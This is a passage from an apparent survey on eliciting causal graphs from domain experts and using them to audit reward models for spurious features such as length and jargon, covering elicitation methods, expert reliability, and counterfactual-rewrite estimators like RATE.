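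Applying the method to preference pairs would be risky, because the pairs record annotators' approval, which can differ from quality. If annotators simply like long answers, the tests will find an association between length and the labels that the warnings don't explain. A clinician who mistakes the labels for quality would then add an arrow from length to quality. The correct fix is to give approval its own node. An unlisted common cause can make a test fail in the same way, and in that case an arrow in either direction between the two listed variables would be wrong.

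### Choosing the next question

Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg (2026), in *Causal Preference Elicitation*, start with a large set of candidate graphs, usually derived from data, and give each a weight. Their method picks a pair of variables, i and j, and the expert chooses one of three answers: i causes j directly, j causes i directly, or there is no direct arrow. The method allows for mistakes by assigning each answer a probability under each candidate graph:

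- P(no direct arrow) = 1 − e
- P(i → j) = e × d
- P(j → i) = e × (1 − d)

Here e is the probability that the expert believes there is an arrow, and d is the probability that the expert then points it from i to j. Both come from sigmoid functions of the effect sizes in the candidate graph, so the expert is more likely to report a stronger effect. Two other parameters set how sharp the expert's judgement is. After each answer, the method multiplies every graph's weight by the probability of that answer under the graph, then rescales the weights to sum to one.

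Suppose two candidate graphs remain in the medical example, with equal weights, and they differ only in whether length leads to warnings or warnings lead to length. Suppose also that the expert detects a real arrow 90% of the time and, after detecting it, gets its direction right 80% of the time. The answer "length → warnings" then has a probability of 0.72 under the first graph and 0.18 under the second, so it raises the first graph's weight from 50% to 80%. The answer "no direct arrow" would leave the weights unchanged, since it is equally likely under both graphs.

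The method chooses the question with the largest expected information gain. This is the uncertainty about the expert's answer when predictions are averaged over all the graphs, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the true graph were known. A question about length and warnings has an expected gain of 0.25 bits, while one about warnings and quality has none because both graphs predict the same answers. Experts therefore spend their time on the pairs for which plausible graphs predict different answers.

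Bonilla and colleagues tested the method with simulated experts. On a set of measurements of 11 proteins, after 40 questions the graph needed about 14 fewer arrow corrections to match a published reference network. Forty questions is a lot for 11 proteins, which form only 55 pairs, but 40 randomly chosen questions did worse. The method also held up fairly well when the simulated experts were noisier than it assumed or biased towards one direction. However, it requires experts to be more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. If a whole profession shares a misconception, asking more of its members will increase the method's confidence in the wrong answer.

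### Letting the data decide

Many algorithms treat expert knowledge as a fixed constraint. If a clinician wrongly rules out an arrow, no amount of data will restore it. *From Guess2Graph* (Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues, 2025) uses experts' guesses only to decide the order of statistical tests.

Guess2Graph builds on the PC algorithm, a standard method that starts with a link between every two variables. The algorithm removes a link if a test finds that the two variables are independent when some set of other variables is held fixed. The order of the tests would not matter with unlimited data, but it matters in a small sample because removing a false link early leaves fewer tests that could delete a real link by mistake. Guess2Graph therefore starts by testing the links that the expert believes are false, and removes them only if they fail a test.

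Even if every guess is wrong, the procedure converges on the true graph as the amount of data grows, if the PC algorithm's usual assumptions hold, including that no common cause is missing. In small samples, a redesigned version called gPC-Guess is on average at least as likely to get every link right as the same algorithm with a random order, if the expert is right about each pair at least half the time. The proof assumes that the expert's errors are independent and equally common for real and absent links.

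In experiments, accurate simulated experts raised the score of gPC-Guess on the protein data by over 30 percentage points, while experts below the 50% threshold lowered the same kind of score by about 8%. The comparison with a random order somewhat overstates the benefit, because on synthetic data gPC-Guess outperformed the more conventional versions of the algorithm only when the expert was right at least 70% of the time.

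The drawback of this safety is that experts can't supply information that the data lack. Guess2Graph would leave open whether length leads to warnings or warnings lead to length, even though a clinician or an editor might easily know.

### Loops, contexts and missing variables

Combining experts' answers can create a loop even if no single expert drew one. Suppose one expert draws A → B → C, a second draws B → C → A and a third draws C → A → B. Two of the three experts drew each of the arrows A → B, B → C and C → A, so a majority vote keeps all three arrows, and the loop they form makes the causal graph invalid. Time tiers rule out loops between tiers but not within one. Bonilla and colleagues' method rejects any candidate graph that contains a loop.

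Other loops reflect real feedback. For example, warnings make an answer longer, but a writer who runs out of room cuts warnings. The usual remedy, which Nicholson and colleagues mention in the tuberculosis report, is to split the process into time steps. In the medical example, "length" would become two variables, the word limit before writing and the word count afterwards. An expert could then draw word limit → warnings → word count without creating a loop.

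Arrows can also depend on context. A warning about urgent care improves an answer about chest pain but may only clutter one about renewing a prescription. An interviewer can handle this by asking about one kind of patient question at a time, though this takes more questions. *Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery* (Björkman, Loria and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses an expert's answers to learn several alternative graphs at once. The method recovered graphs more accurately on synthetic data, but the expert in that test was simulated.

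The hardest problem is a variable that nobody names. Rodrigues and colleagues explicitly asked for missing common causes and still had to add a node for unmeasured ones, because there was no time in the workshop to rule them out. The methods of Bonilla and colleagues and of Hiremath and colleagues assume that there are no unmeasured common causes. *Expert-Aided Causal Discovery of Ancestral Graphs* (2023) relaxes this assumption and also allows for noisy answers from experts. But an expert can judge a spurious feature only if someone has listed it. A clinician who lists what makes medical advice good is unlikely to mention whether the conclusion is in a box or under a heading, yet that difference caused errors in one of the reward models that Wu and colleagues tested.

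## How reliable experts' causal graphs are

Even when every relevant variable is on the list, experts can put the arrows in the wrong places. Studies of accuracy measure how often experts' answers are right, which requires cases where the correct answer is already known. Studies of agreement measure how often two people give the same answer, which may still be wrong. For example, eight physicians could all mistakenly believe that jargon makes a response better for patients.

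### A trial with a known answer

The Coronary Drug Project was a trial of drugs for preventing heart disease. According to *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*, 32.7% of the patients in its placebo group took less than 80% of their doses. Those who took the placebo faithfully survived more often than those who didn't. Some researchers concluded from this difference that adjusting a trial for adherence is generally impossible, according to Murray and Hernán (2018) in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*. A placebo has no active ingredient, so taking it should not prevent deaths, and the difference presumably comes from confounders such as the patients' general health. An analysis that adjusts for the right variables should therefore find that taking the placebo had almost no effect on survival.

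In *Synthesizing Subject-matter Expertise for Variable Selection in Causal Effect Estimation*, Debertin, Jurado Vélez and colleagues (2024) used this trial to compare approaches to choosing the variables and arrows in a causal graph. They used each approach to draw a graph of the effect of adherence on mortality. From each graph they derived minimal adjustment sets, the smallest groups of variables that would remove the confounding if the graph were right. They then estimated the effect, adjusting for each set in turn.

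Adjusting only for patients' characteristics at the start of the trial gave similar, biased estimates with all the sets. Including variables that predict death but don't confound the comparison made the estimates more precise, though the choice of graph hardly affected the bias.

The graphs performed differently once Debertin and colleagues also adjusted for characteristics that change during the trial. A patient whose heart gets worse may stop taking the tablets and is also more likely to die, and data from the first day can't capture that. The researchers adjusted for these changes with inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to patients whose adherence was unusual for people in their condition, so that adherence no longer depends on the measured characteristics in the reweighted group. The best estimates came from the graph built with a focus on prognostic factors, the variables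 that predict death. Variables that predict only adherence may make the bias harder to control. Debertin and colleagues recommend starting any hand-drawn graph by listing all the potential prognostic factors.

For a reward model, this would mean first asking clinicians for everything that makes an answer better or worse for a patient, then asking what tends to accompany length or technical vocabulary. That seems a good way to list the causal features, but the spurious ones would have to come from another source because they don't affect quality.

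The trial is a weak test of individual arrows. Many graphs imply the same adjustment set, so a graph with several wrong arrows can still lead to the right estimate. But in an audit, one wrong arrow from vocabulary to quality would be enough to make a reward model's bias towards jargon look legitimate. A poor estimate isn't necessarily the experts' fault either, because no arrangement of the measured variables will remove bias from a confounder that nobody measured. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* searched a comprehensive set of risk factors from another large study, the Women's Health Initiative, and found none that explained the link between placebo adherence and several outcomes.

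A follow-up, *Can algorithms replace expert knowledge for causal inference*, tested whether a novice with software could replace the experts. The figures here come from an AI-written overview (2026) of the paper, so they deserve some caution. The study ran four causal discovery algorithms, which infer graphs from data, on 39 baseline variables from the placebo group. Varying the settings and the amount of prior knowledge produced 15 adjustment sets. With baseline variables alone, these sets removed about 36% of the bias, similar to earlier published analyses. With characteristics that change over time, they left more bias than the variables selected by the trial's expert team. Only about half of the analyses were compatible with the true effect of zero.

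The experts therefore did better than algorithms used by a novice, which is a fairly low standard. Much of the novice's difficulty was in choosing an algorithm and its settings, and in interpreting outputs that contained loops. Tench and Demeester (2026), in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery*, also note that healthcare practitioners have many competing algorithms and no clear best choice. They propose averaging the algorithms under an expert's guidance, which still depends on how good the expert is.

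### Judging one arrow at a time

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Learning Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, asked 20 people about individual pairs of variables from Asia, a small, well-known network about diagnosing lung disease. The network has eight arrows between eight variables, including smoking, tuberculosis and a visit to Asia. The participants read a description of each variable but did not see the network.

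Lin and colleagues report how the participants' scores were spread, but not how accurate they were. Some participants were consistently confident, while others varied a lot from one question to the next. Participants broadly agreed on some pairs and disagreed a lot on others. Lin and colleagues call the participants "expert informants", but the study is evidence only that such people's causal judgements vary widely, and it provides little basis for estimating how accurate a physician would be.

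Even a perfectly informed respondent could do badly on such a test. In the Asia network, smoking causes lung cancer, and lung cancer leads to breathlessness. A lung specialist who is asked whether smoking influences breathlessness will correctly say yes, but the network has no arrow between the two. The network's eight variables form 28 pairs. In 18 of them, one variable influences the other, directly or through other variables, but only eight pairs have an arrow. If the specialist answered "Does X influence Y?" correctly every time and someone drew an arrow for each yes, ten of the 18 arrows would not be in the network.

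The specialist would still have put every cause before its effects. Lin and colleagues argue that asking imperfect experts about causal order is more robust than asking them about arrows, and often requires fewer answers. But an audit needs more than causal order. Length comes before quality whether it affects quality directly or only through the warnings, and a reward model should reward length itself only if the effect is direct.

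People also infer direct effects that don't exist when they learn a system for themselves. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) reviews experiments in which participants try to work out how an unfamiliar system is connected. When the true structure was a chain X → Y → Z, participants often believed there was also a direct arrow from X to Z. In the medical example, this mistake would add an arrow from length to quality that bypasses the warnings, and developers who trusted that arrow would leave a bias towards padding uncorrected.

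Success in these experiments varies widely. In one by Coenen and colleagues, participants could change the variables freely and chose the correct one of two three-variable graphs 87% of the time. In one by Lagnado and Sloman, participants watched 50 trials without intervening and did no better than chance at choosing the correct one of five graphs. According to the review, people do better when they can intervene, know the timing of events or have strong prior knowledge, and when each effect has few causes and little noise.

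Clinicians meet some of these conditions. They have strong prior knowledge of diseases, and they know from experience what can happen when someone ignores a stiff neck. But an answer's quality has many causes, and a clinician can seldom rewrite an answer in plainer words and see whether the patient does better. Clinicians are therefore probably more reliable about diagnoses and warnings than about vocabulary and tone, but an audit for spurious features depends most on their judgments about vocabulary and tone.

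How people state their beliefs also matters. In an experiment by Ambuehl and Huang, which the review describes, participants interacted with a system of three variables for 100 rounds. They then stated what they believed various interventions would do, and drew a graph. The stated beliefs predicted their later choices well, but the drawings predicted neither the choices nor the stated beliefs. One possible reason is that leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, and people who draw graphs may not realise this. A trained facilitator could explain it, so the result may not carry over to a well-run workshop. The result still favours asking clinicians what would happen if an editor changed only one feature, and deriving the arrows from their answers.

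### Agreement about what someone meant

The same review reports that when one person identifies a causal link, there is a 77% chance that a second person identifies it too. The two people are research assistants who coded other people's explanations, so the figure doesn't measure how well experts agree. It comes from Andre, Haaland and colleagues (2026), who asked more than 10,000 US households and 100 academic experts what they thought had caused a surge in inflation. Respondents answered in full sentences, and the two assistants turned the answers into causal graphs.

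The two assistants read the same text, so the 77% measures how reliably people translate prose into arrows. It doesn't show that the respondents agreed with each other or that anyone was right about inflation, and the households' explanations differed widely.

Agreement falls quickly as graphs get larger. If the assistants' disagreements on different links are independent, the second assistant has a 0.77 × 0.77, or about 59%, chance of confirming both links in a path such as length → warnings → quality. The assistants agreed exactly on the whole graph in 51% of cases, but many of these graphs were presumably simple lists of factors that each affect inflation directly. When one assistant drew a graph with at least one indirect effect, the other drew the same graph only 21% of the time.

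Ambuehl and colleagues conclude that verbal accounts may be enough to identify which variables people have in mind, but that identifying the relations between those variables may require a more formal method. If a company interviewed physicians and had its own staff draw the graph, the graph would probably miss much of the structure the physicians had in mind. The physicians should at least check each arrow afterwards, as the experts on childhood urinary infections did.

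Other studies measure laypeople's agreement with experts. In *Belief Miner*, Salim, Hoque and Mueller (2024) had 94 crowd workers build small causal networks about climate change and compared them with links from climate scientists and other domain experts. They then revised the interface and procedure and repeated the study with 101 workers, whose networks matched the experts' more closely, so some of the original disagreement may have come from the tool. In both studies, workers with flawed beliefs reported less confidence in their networks, so it seems worth recording how sure each respondent is. The experts' links served as the standard, so if all the experts shared a mistake, workers who avoided it would have counted as wrong.

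### How much a panel helps

Averaging over several experts should remove some of their mistakes. How many it removes depends on whether the experts make the same ones.

Ignoring the direction of the arrows, a network the size of Asia has 28 pairs of variables, of which 8 are linked and 20 aren't. If an expert is right 80% of the time about both linked and unlinked pairs, they will report on average 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 true links and 0.2 × 20 = 4 false ones, so only about 62% of the reported links are real. False links are this common because there are many more unlinked pairs than linked ones.

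Now let five such experts vote on each pair. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

The majority therefore reports 7.5 true links and 1.2 false ones, and 87% of its links are real.

Independence is a generous assumption for people who went to similar medical schools and read the same guidelines. Suppose that on a random half of the pairs all the experts repeat what they were taught, so that they all give the same answer, which is still right 80% of the time. On the other half they judge independently. Voting then helps only with the second half:

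| Who decides | True links | False links | Share of reported links that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 6.4 | 4.0 | 62% |
| Five experts, independent errors | 7.5 | 1.2 | 87% |
| Five experts, same answer on half the pairs | 7.0 | 2.6 | 73% |
| Unlimited experts, same answer on half the pairs | 7.2 | 2.0 | 78% |

A panel of experts who share this much training does worse than the five independent experts, however many members it has. Adding members eventually removes all the independent errors but leaves two false links that the whole profession believes in.

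Voting can even make errors more likely when experts have been taught something false. If each of five experts has an 80% chance of being wrong about a question, the majority will be wrong 94% of the time. This might happen with technical vocabulary, since physicians spend years learning to use precise terms and may take them as a sign of competence. Even if every physician included an arrow for technical vocabulary, that would be weak evidence that it belongs in the graph.

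Shared errors can also come from the questions experts are asked. In the tuberculosis study, a misunderstanding about the possible test results led the panel to reject a valid arrow. A larger panel with the same questionnaire would quite likely have rejected it too.

In the medical example, the audit depends mainly on the four questions about whether a feature affects quality. An expert who is right 80% of the time, independently from question to question, gets all four right only 41% of the time. A majority vote of five such experts, independent of one another, gets all four right 79% of the time. So even under these generous assumptions, the panel has about a one-in-five chance of misclassifying at least one feature.

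Developers can help keep experts' errors independent by collecting their answers before any discussion, as the Delphi method does in its first round, and by recruiting people with different training. Nurses or patients may well be better than physicians at judging whether jargon makes a response hard to understand.

Giving better experts more weight is another option. Lin and colleagues simulated one good expert, three moderate ones and a poor one on a network of 37 variables. Weighting the experts by their accuracy recovered the causal order more clearly than simple averaging. The researchers knew each expert's accuracy because they simulated the experts, but a company would have to estimate accuracy from test questions with known answers, and an expert who does well on questions about disease may not do well on questions about writing.

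### Graphs in leading medical journals

Medicine probably has more practice with causal graphs than any other field, and its published graphs show how carefully it uses them. Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, audited 72 graphs from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*. All of them were used to choose the variables for an analysis.

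The studies reported experts' involvement for only 11 of the 72 graphs (15%). Experts may have helped with many more, because medical researchers often know the field themselves. For 50 graphs (70%), the studies gave no basis for the arrows, so a reader who doubts an arrow has nothing to check it against. For another 11, they cited published evidence, and for the remaining 11, they referred to supporting evidence without citing it.

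Researchers also often departed from their own graphs. In 39 of 72 cases (54%), the analysis adjusted for a different set of variables than the graph implied. Nineteen analyses left out confounders that were in the graph, 15 of them because of missing data. Twenty-three adjusted for variables that the graph gave no reason to include, and in seven of these the variables were not in the graph at all. Deng and Du did not examine whether the departures changed any results, so some may have been harmless.

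Researchers reported drawing only 26 of the graphs (36%) at the design stage. Timing would matter even more in an audit of a reward model, because developers can score thousands of answers in minutes, see that their model gives longer answers higher scores, and then find a physician who agrees that thorough answers are longer. Fixing the graph and the reason for each arrow before anyone looks at the scores would prevent this.

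Common effects were also rare, appearing in three of the 72 graphs. Omitting them may be reasonable in a cohort study where selection is not a concern. A company that filters its preference pairs can't omit them, because in the medical example, selection created the link between warmth and wrong diagnoses.

### Language models in place of experts

Physicians' time is expensive, while a language model can answer hundreds of questions about pairs of variables in a few minutes. Lin and colleagues imagine crowds of both people and language models. They instruct the model to rate each pair from −10 to +10, where +10 means strong evidence that the first variable is upstream of the second and −10 means the reverse. The model then reviews its ratings and revises the uncertain ones.

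A theoretical result suggests that a capable model could do this well. According to Ambuehl and colleagues, Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that any agent that generalises well across a suitable range of changed conditions must have learned, at least implicitly, a causal model of the relevant variables. But the proof doesn't establish that a given language model generalises that well, or that it uses its causal model to answer questions about an arrow in a causal graph.

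Measuring a language model's accuracy is difficult because the best-known test networks are public. The Asia network, for example, appears in full in many papers and tutorials, so a model that reproduces it may only be recalling it. Brouillard, Squires and colleagues (2025) criticise research on causal discovery for still relying on toy datasets and simple metrics, and the criticism applies especially to tests of language models. A perfect score on Asia would be little evidence of the model's accuracy on an arrow that nobody has published, such as one from a reassuring tone to the quality of advice about chest pain.

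Recall can be useful. Most physicians also know from reading, rather than from their own research, that smoking causes lung cancer. But a test on public graphs measures performance on questions whose answers are in the training text, and most of the questions in an audit are not answered there. A fairer test would have physicians and language models answer the same questions about a new network that stays unpublished until the test is over. Researchers could also alter a known network, for example by describing a fictional disease in which one of the usual arrows is reversed, so that a recalled answer would be wrong.

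Several language models are no substitute for a panel of experts either. Repeated answers from one model tend to contain the same errors. Different models have learned from much of the same text, so they may be more like experts who repeat what they were taught than experts who form their views independently.

A bigger concern with using a language model to draw the causal graph for an audit is that the reward model is also built from a language model. If both models treat jargon or flattery as improving an answer, the graph will include an arrow from that feature to answer quality, the reward model will reward the feature, and the audit will miss the error. There is some evidence of this risk in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, where language models acting as judges favoured flattery much more often than people did. Physicians also have biases, but these are less likely to match the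 reward model's unless physicians labelled its training data.

An unreliable adviser is safest to use when data can overrule it, as in Guess2Graph, which Hiremath and colleagues intended for language models as well as people. But this works only if the data measure the right outcome. If a language model mistakes approval for quality and the only data are preference labels, the labels will confirm the mistake.

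## Testing a reward model against an expert's causal graph

Developers can test a reward model against an expert's graph without preference labels. They change one feature of an answer, score the answer again, and check whether the score changes as quality should according to the graph.

Software engineers already test programs against causal graphs. *Testing Causality in Scientific Modelling Software* (Clark, Prifling and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to test simulations such as Covasim, a model of the spread of COVID-19. For most scenarios nobody knows what the correct output would be, so the tester draws a causal graph of how the inputs should affect the outputs and checks those effects instead. Reward models have the same problem. A physician can't say whether an answer about chest pain deserves a score of 3.2, but may well know that replacing "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction"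 shouldn't change the score.

A missing arrow in the causal graph is as useful for testing as an arrow. Foster, Hierons and colleagues (2025) test both in a later version of the method, described in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables*. In a driving simulator, for example, a missing arrow between the model of the car and the number of traffic offences means that the first should have no effect on the second. They conclude that an effect exists if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

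Unlike the tester's graph, which describes the program itself, a physician's graph describes what makes an answer good. An audit of a reward model therefore replaces quality in the graph with the reward model's score and checks whether the same arrows hold.

### The audit step by step

1. Experts and developers list features of answers that might affect the score, such as warnings, vocabulary and length.
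2. The experts mark each feature's role by drawing a causal graph. They record whether the feature has a path to quality, which other features the path runs through, and whether the effect is good or bad. They finish before anyone looks at the scores.
3. For each feature, an editor or a language model makes edited pairs. Each pair consists of an answer and a rewritten copy that differ, as far as possible, in that feature only.
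4. The reward model scores both versions, and the developers average the difference over all the pairs.
5. The developers compare the results with the graph and flag the mismatches:

| Role in the graph | The score changes | The score doesn't change |
|---|---|---|
| Path to quality | Expected, if the direction is right | Flag: the model ignores a causal feature |
| No path to quality | Flag: the model rewards or penalises a spurious feature | Expected |

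Most research on reward models looks for spurious features, but a reward model can also ignore causal ones. One that ignores urgent-care warnings, for example, doesn't train the policy to write them. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* that the two faults need separate tests. They built a score for how well an answer matches the intent of its prompt. The score was higher for an answer than for a restyled copy with the same facts in up to 87.7% of cases, but it was close to chance at distinguishing chosen from rejected answers in preference data. They meant the score to supplement a reward model, and it would not work as a replacement for one.

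### Total and direct effects

The quantity in step 4 is an average treatment effect. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define it for a reward model R as

ATE = E[R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0))]

Here x is the prompt, y(1) is an answer with the feature, y(0) is the same answer without it, and E is the average over prompts and answers. One can also average only over answers that originally had the feature, or only over those that lacked it, and the two results can differ considerably. For example, writers tend to include warnings where patients need them, so deleting existing warnings probably does more harm than adding new ones does good. For spurious features, the average over answers that lacked the feature is probably more relevant, because a policy in training can raise its score by adding the feature.

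In this definition, y(1) and y(0) are identical in every other respect, so the ATE is a direct effect. The ideal counterfactual of Srivastava and colleagues instead lets a change pass on to everything that the feature affects, which gives a total effect. For technical vocabulary the two are the same, because no arrows lead out of it in the example's graph. For length they differ. Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 points for every extra hundred words and 0.8 points for every warning, and that writers with room for another hundred words add one warning half the time. Then:

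- direct effect of a hundred words = 0.3
- total effect of a hundred words = 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7

In the physicians' graph, length improves quality only through the warnings. A good reward model should therefore show a positive total effect, so the 0.7 is not evidence of a fault. But the 0.3 is a reward for words that contain no warnings, which does suggest a fault.

The rule in step 5 also needs some care, because length does have a path to quality, through the warnings, and a developer who only looked for a path would never flag it. The edit has to keep the warnings the same, which blocks that path. No other path leads from length to quality, so any remaining change in the score is a fault. The total effect is useful for other questions, such as how much average scores would rise if the company raised its writers' word limit.

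The instruction to the editor determines which effect the pairs measure. "Make this answer longer" lets the warnings vary, while "make this answer longer without adding any advice" is meant to keep them fixed. Even a strict instruction may not work. Bharadwaj and colleagues told a language model to lengthen answers and change nothing else, but in one of their sample pairs, the short answer lists some benefits of regular exercise and the long one also specifies at least 30 minutes a day. A patient might find that useful, so the pair partly measures the effect of better advice.

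An average can also hide effects that depend on context. A reward model might favour technical vocabulary when the patient's question is technical and penalise it when the question is plain, so that the average effect is near zero. For such cases, Foster and colleagues add an interaction term to the regression, Y = aX + bZ + cXZ + d, where c measures how much the effect of X changes with Z. In the medical example, X would be technical vocabulary in the answer and Z would be how technical the question is.

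### Rewriting the rewrite

Language models that rewrite an answer often change more than the instruction asks for. Reber and colleagues added typing errors only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured whether beginning with a vowel affected a reward model's score. The true effect should be about zero. When GPT-4o rewrote reviews to begin with a consonant, it also corrected typing errors, which nobody had asked it to do. One misspelt review scored −7.6 before the rewrite and −5.6 after it, so comparing the two scores makes the initial vowel appear to lower the score by two points.

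RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) corrects for unintended changes, such as corrected spelling, by rewriting the answer twice and comparing the rewrites. GPT-4o rewrote the same review again so that it began with a vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites have corrected spelling, so the difference between their scores is zero, as it should be.

In general, let Re(y, w) be the answer after the rewriter has set the feature to w, where 1 means present and 0 means absent. Leaving out the prompt, the estimate for a single answer y is:

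- if y had the feature: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))
- if y lacked the feature: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

RATE is the average of these differences over all the answers. The original answer's score does not appear in either formula.

Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's unintended changes follow the same distribution whether it is adding or removing the feature. The second is that the effect of these changes on the score doesn't depend on whether the feature is present.

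Correcting spelling probably satisfies the first assumption, but adding jargon may not. Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE, and one of their sample edits turns "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight" into a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". The technical version adds a claim about the breakdown of fat. If rewriting into technical language tends to add claims and rewriting into plain language tends to remove them, the unintended changes depend on the direction of the rewrite, and a second rewrite won't cancel them.

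RATE did well in tests where the researchers had good reason to expect no effect. In one, they added more and more typing errors to the reviews that began with a vowel. RATE's estimate stayed near zero, while the single-rewrite estimate and a naive comparison of reviews with and without the feature both became increasingly negative. In another, they measured the effect of length on a classifier that detects positive sentiment, using sets of 9,374 reviews in which length and sentiment ranged from unrelated to perfectly correlated. As the correlation increased, the naive estimate rose, the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards, and RATE's estimate barely changed.

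On leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger effect estimates than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. That probably isn't true in general, since Fein and colleagues padded answers directly and still found length biases in all five reward models they tested. But using RATE can change the conclusion about a particular model. NCSOFT tried to remove several biases, including length bias, from an earlier reward model. By RATE's estimate, the new model improved less on length than it first appeared to, and may have started to penalise complexity.

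Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, so most of the cost of an audit would be the experts' time. Experts should spend some of that time checking the edits, because no automatic standard exists for a good rewrite. In one of Reber and colleagues' failed examples, the rewrite of a neutral question about folding clothes contained the phrase "annoyingly the same size". Anyone can spot that error, but only someone with medical knowledge would notice that a rewrite had weakened a warning. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a study of matching patients to clinical trials, has a suitable procedure for checking edits. A clinician sees the original patient chart beside the edited one, with the changes highlighted, marks the edit as clinically valid or not, and gives a one-line reason.

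Developers can test some features by adding a short piece of text instead of rewriting. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measures sycophancy in language models by adding a phrase to the prompt that favours or opposes a particular response, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. When the task was to pick the better of two answers, Mistral Large 3 had an average sycophancy score of 1.35 on a logarithmic scale, which means it picked an answer about 22 times as often when the user favoured it as when the user opposed it. In a medical audit, developers could add one standard sentence about when to seek urgent care. This wouldn't work for vocabulary, because changing it means changing words throughout the answer.

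### Deciding whether an effect is real

Rewriting a response can shift its score even when the feature under test has no effect. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) audits models that grade edited images. It counts an effect only if it is larger than both the variation when the same judge grades the same image again and the effect of a sham edit, which serves as a placebo. For ratings of editing quality, 34 of 55 effects met this standard. For a reward model, a sham edit could be a paraphrase that leaves every listed feature unchanged.

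Another safeguard is to test both adding and removing a feature. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to suggest why a reward model scored one answer higher than another. It checked each suggestion by adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. For one reward model, 65% of the best version's suggestions passed the first check, 59% passed the second, and 48% passed both. An audit that only adds features would therefore accept some effects that fail the removal check.

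Showing that a feature doesn't affect a reward model's scores is harder than showing that it does. With only ten edited pairs, most confidence intervals would include zero, so nearly every feature would seem to have no effect. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026), an audit of how language models choose between physicians, handles this with equivalence tests. It sets a range of negligible effects in advance, then checks whether the whole confidence interval lies within that range. Showing that a reward model doesn't use a spurious feature would require the same test.

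That study also varied eight attributes of invented physicians, including patient ratings and number of reviews, randomly and independently, so it could measure all eight effects from one dataset. This design is efficient for profiles made up of separate fields, but it would be difficult to vary eight features of a medical answer independently without making the text incoherent.

### A worked audit

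Suppose the company makes 200 edited pairs that differ in technical vocabulary, and its reward model prefers the more technical version in 130 of them, or 65%. If the model were indifferent, the expected number would be 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.07. So

z = (130 − 100) / 7.07 = 4.2

A reward model with no preference either way would produce a result this far from 100 less than once in 10,000 audits. The 95% confidence interval for the preference rate is about 58% to 72%. Vocabulary has no path to quality in the physicians' graph, so the audit flags it.

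The company will test other features too. If it tested 12 features that the model ignored, each at a 5% threshold, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by 12, and the result for vocabulary easily meets this stricter threshold. To judge the size of the effect, the company could compare the average difference in score with the model's average reward for correcting a diagnosis.

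Comparing the rate with 50% makes sense only if vocabulary has no effect on quality. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, reward models preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, which looks close to indifference, while the majority of human judges preferred it in only 20.9%. If physicians believed that jargon made answers worse for patients, their graph would have a negative arrow from vocabulary to quality, and the same 47.5% would suggest that the model was ignoring a causal feature.

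Now suppose the reward model responds to 12 listed features, six causal and six spurious, and the tests detect all 12 effects. The panel of experts judges each feature's role correctly 80% of the time. On average, the audit gives these results:

| True role | Panel marks it spurious | Panel marks it causal |
|---|---|---|
| 6 spurious features | 4.8 correctly flagged | 1.2 missed |
| 6 causal features | 1.2 wrongly flagged | 4.8 correctly accepted |

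One flag in five is wrong. That proportion depends heavily on how many features are spurious. If only two of the 12 were spurious, the same panel would flag 1.6 spurious features and 2 causal ones on average, so most flags would be wrong. If six were spurious and the panel was right 94% of the time, like the five independent experts in the earlier calculation, it would flag about 5.7 spurious features and 0.3 causal ones.

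Wrongly flagging a feature as spurious can do more damage than missing a spurious one. A miss leaves the reward model as it was, but if the company wrongly flags urgent-care warnings and trains the reward model to ignore them, the answers could become more dangerous. It seems sensible to have other experts review each flag before anyone changes the reward model.

If the model also responded to four spurious features that nobody had listed, the audit would miss all four and find only 4.8 out of ten. Automated searches can suggest more candidates, and statistics can help estimate how much remains. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, use a method that ecologists developed for counting animals. They ask programs for features that predict people's preferences, in several rounds, and estimate a limit on the value of everything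 still undiscovered:

undiscovered value ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

G is the improvement in prediction from the latest round, and μ is the share of that round's suggestions that were new. If four of the last 40 suggestions were new, μ is 0.1, and the undiscovered features would improve prediction by at most a ninth as much as the latest round did. When Spangher and colleagues stopped their searches early at 30 different points, the later gains stayed within this limit every time. The method assumes that the more valuable features generally turn up first, and it covers only features that the same process would eventually suggest.

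### The nearest existing studies

No published study appears to have run this audit on a reward model with causal graphs from human experts. Several studies contain parts of it:

| Study | What it tests | Who decides which features are legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Reward models and AI judges | Mostly crowd workers, by voting on edited pairs |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Reward models | A language model that lists causal attributes |
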